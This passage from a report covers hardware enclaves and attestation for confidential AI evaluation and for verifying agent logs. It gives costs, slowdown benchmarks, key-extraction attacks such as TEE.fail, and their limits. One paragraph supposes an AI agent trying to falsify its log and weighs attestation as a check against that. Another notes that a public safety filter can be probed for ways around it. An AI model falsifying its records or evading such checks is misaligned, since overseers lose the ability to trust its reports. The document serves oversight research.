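The prototype ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Running the model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, and running it on a graphics processor cost $0.12. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

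Trask and colleagues have since used such a processor, an Nvidia H100, to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators didn't want Google to see their questions, which no model had processed, and Google didn't want to hand over the model. Both sides checked an enclave's attestation, then the evaluators sent it their questions and Google sent it the model. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and staff of the nonprofit AVERI judged the answers.

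The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. They couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose all this and say that AVERI accepted the arrangement. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed such evaluations more than computing costs did.

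Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove only that an agent's response had passed through a particular safety filter. Their enclave contains the filter and signs a hash of each prompt and response. In tests, users detected every attempt to change the filter's code, the response or the signed document. But the filter missed 46% of unsafe examples, and since its code has to be public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

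Two other studies measured how much enclaves slow down language models on graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) used the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a company in this field, used the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Setup | Measured overhead |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and safety filter in an Amazon enclave (Jin and colleagues) | 25% to 38% more time |
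| Mistral-7B on one H100 | About 21% more time |
| Qwen3-30B on one H100 | About 27% to 30% more time |
| Several models on one to eight B200s, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1% to 3% lower speed |
| The same hardware with standard software settings | 30% to 40% lower speed |
| Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |

The last three rows differ so much because the slowdown comes from encrypted communication with the graphics processor, which itself computes about as fast as before. Each command to the processor took 15.7 microseconds with encryption, instead of 3.45. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long with encryption. When the software bundled the commands and submitted them together, a step took only 4% longer.

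These figures leave out the attestation itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest a processor and graphics processor together, which is negligible if done once per session but too slow to repeat for every short message. Attesting Amazon's enclaves took about 0.1 seconds in Jin and colleagues' tests.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for several graphics processors at once as the central limitation. Asad and Grunseid's results with eight processors show that this limitation no longer holds within one machine, but they didn't measure clusters, which the largest models need. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on enclaves for everyday use of their models, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems.

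### When the signing key leaks

Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. Anyone who has the key can sign the register value the verifier expects for a piece of software, even if that software never ran. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that defeat this protection on major server processors if the attacker has physical access. The Hacker News (2025) reports that one of them, TEE.fail, extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. The researchers also used extracted keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.

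Intel and AMD, the two main manufacturers, both responded on 28 October 2025 that they do not claim their products resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the research extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but maintains the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and lists no later revision.

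Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. That is right for customers who use an enclave because they don't trust the machine's owner. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees, but after these attacks a provider may be able to do it alone. New chips may not solve this soon. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, early enclaves used stronger encryption for a small amount of memory, and extending it to a server's terabytes would seriously reduce performance.

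How much the attacks matter depends on whom the supervisor suspects. Chun and colleagues distinguish an honest owner whose software has been compromised from a dishonest one. An AI agent that tries to falsify its log is normally in the first situation, because it can run programs but can't open the server's case. Attestation remains useful against the agent if the owner also guards the machine, but it is much weaker evidence if the supervisor suspects the contractor who owns the machine.

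Even when a machine's owner is honest, customers have to consider keys stolen elsewhere, because a verifier that accepts any genuine chip from a manufacturer will also accept a forgery signed with a key stolen from another machine with such a chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe limiting this risk by accepting only particular machines known to be in a physically secure place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* similarly proposes adding a verifiable statement about who has custody of the machine. This statement helps only if the custodian is independent. In the Gemini evaluation, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so its own statement would have added little.

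Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on hardware from several manufacturers. A company trying to forge the result would then have to break every kind of chip that the customer checks. But every enclave would contain the model and the secret questions, so breaking any one enclave would be enough to steal both.
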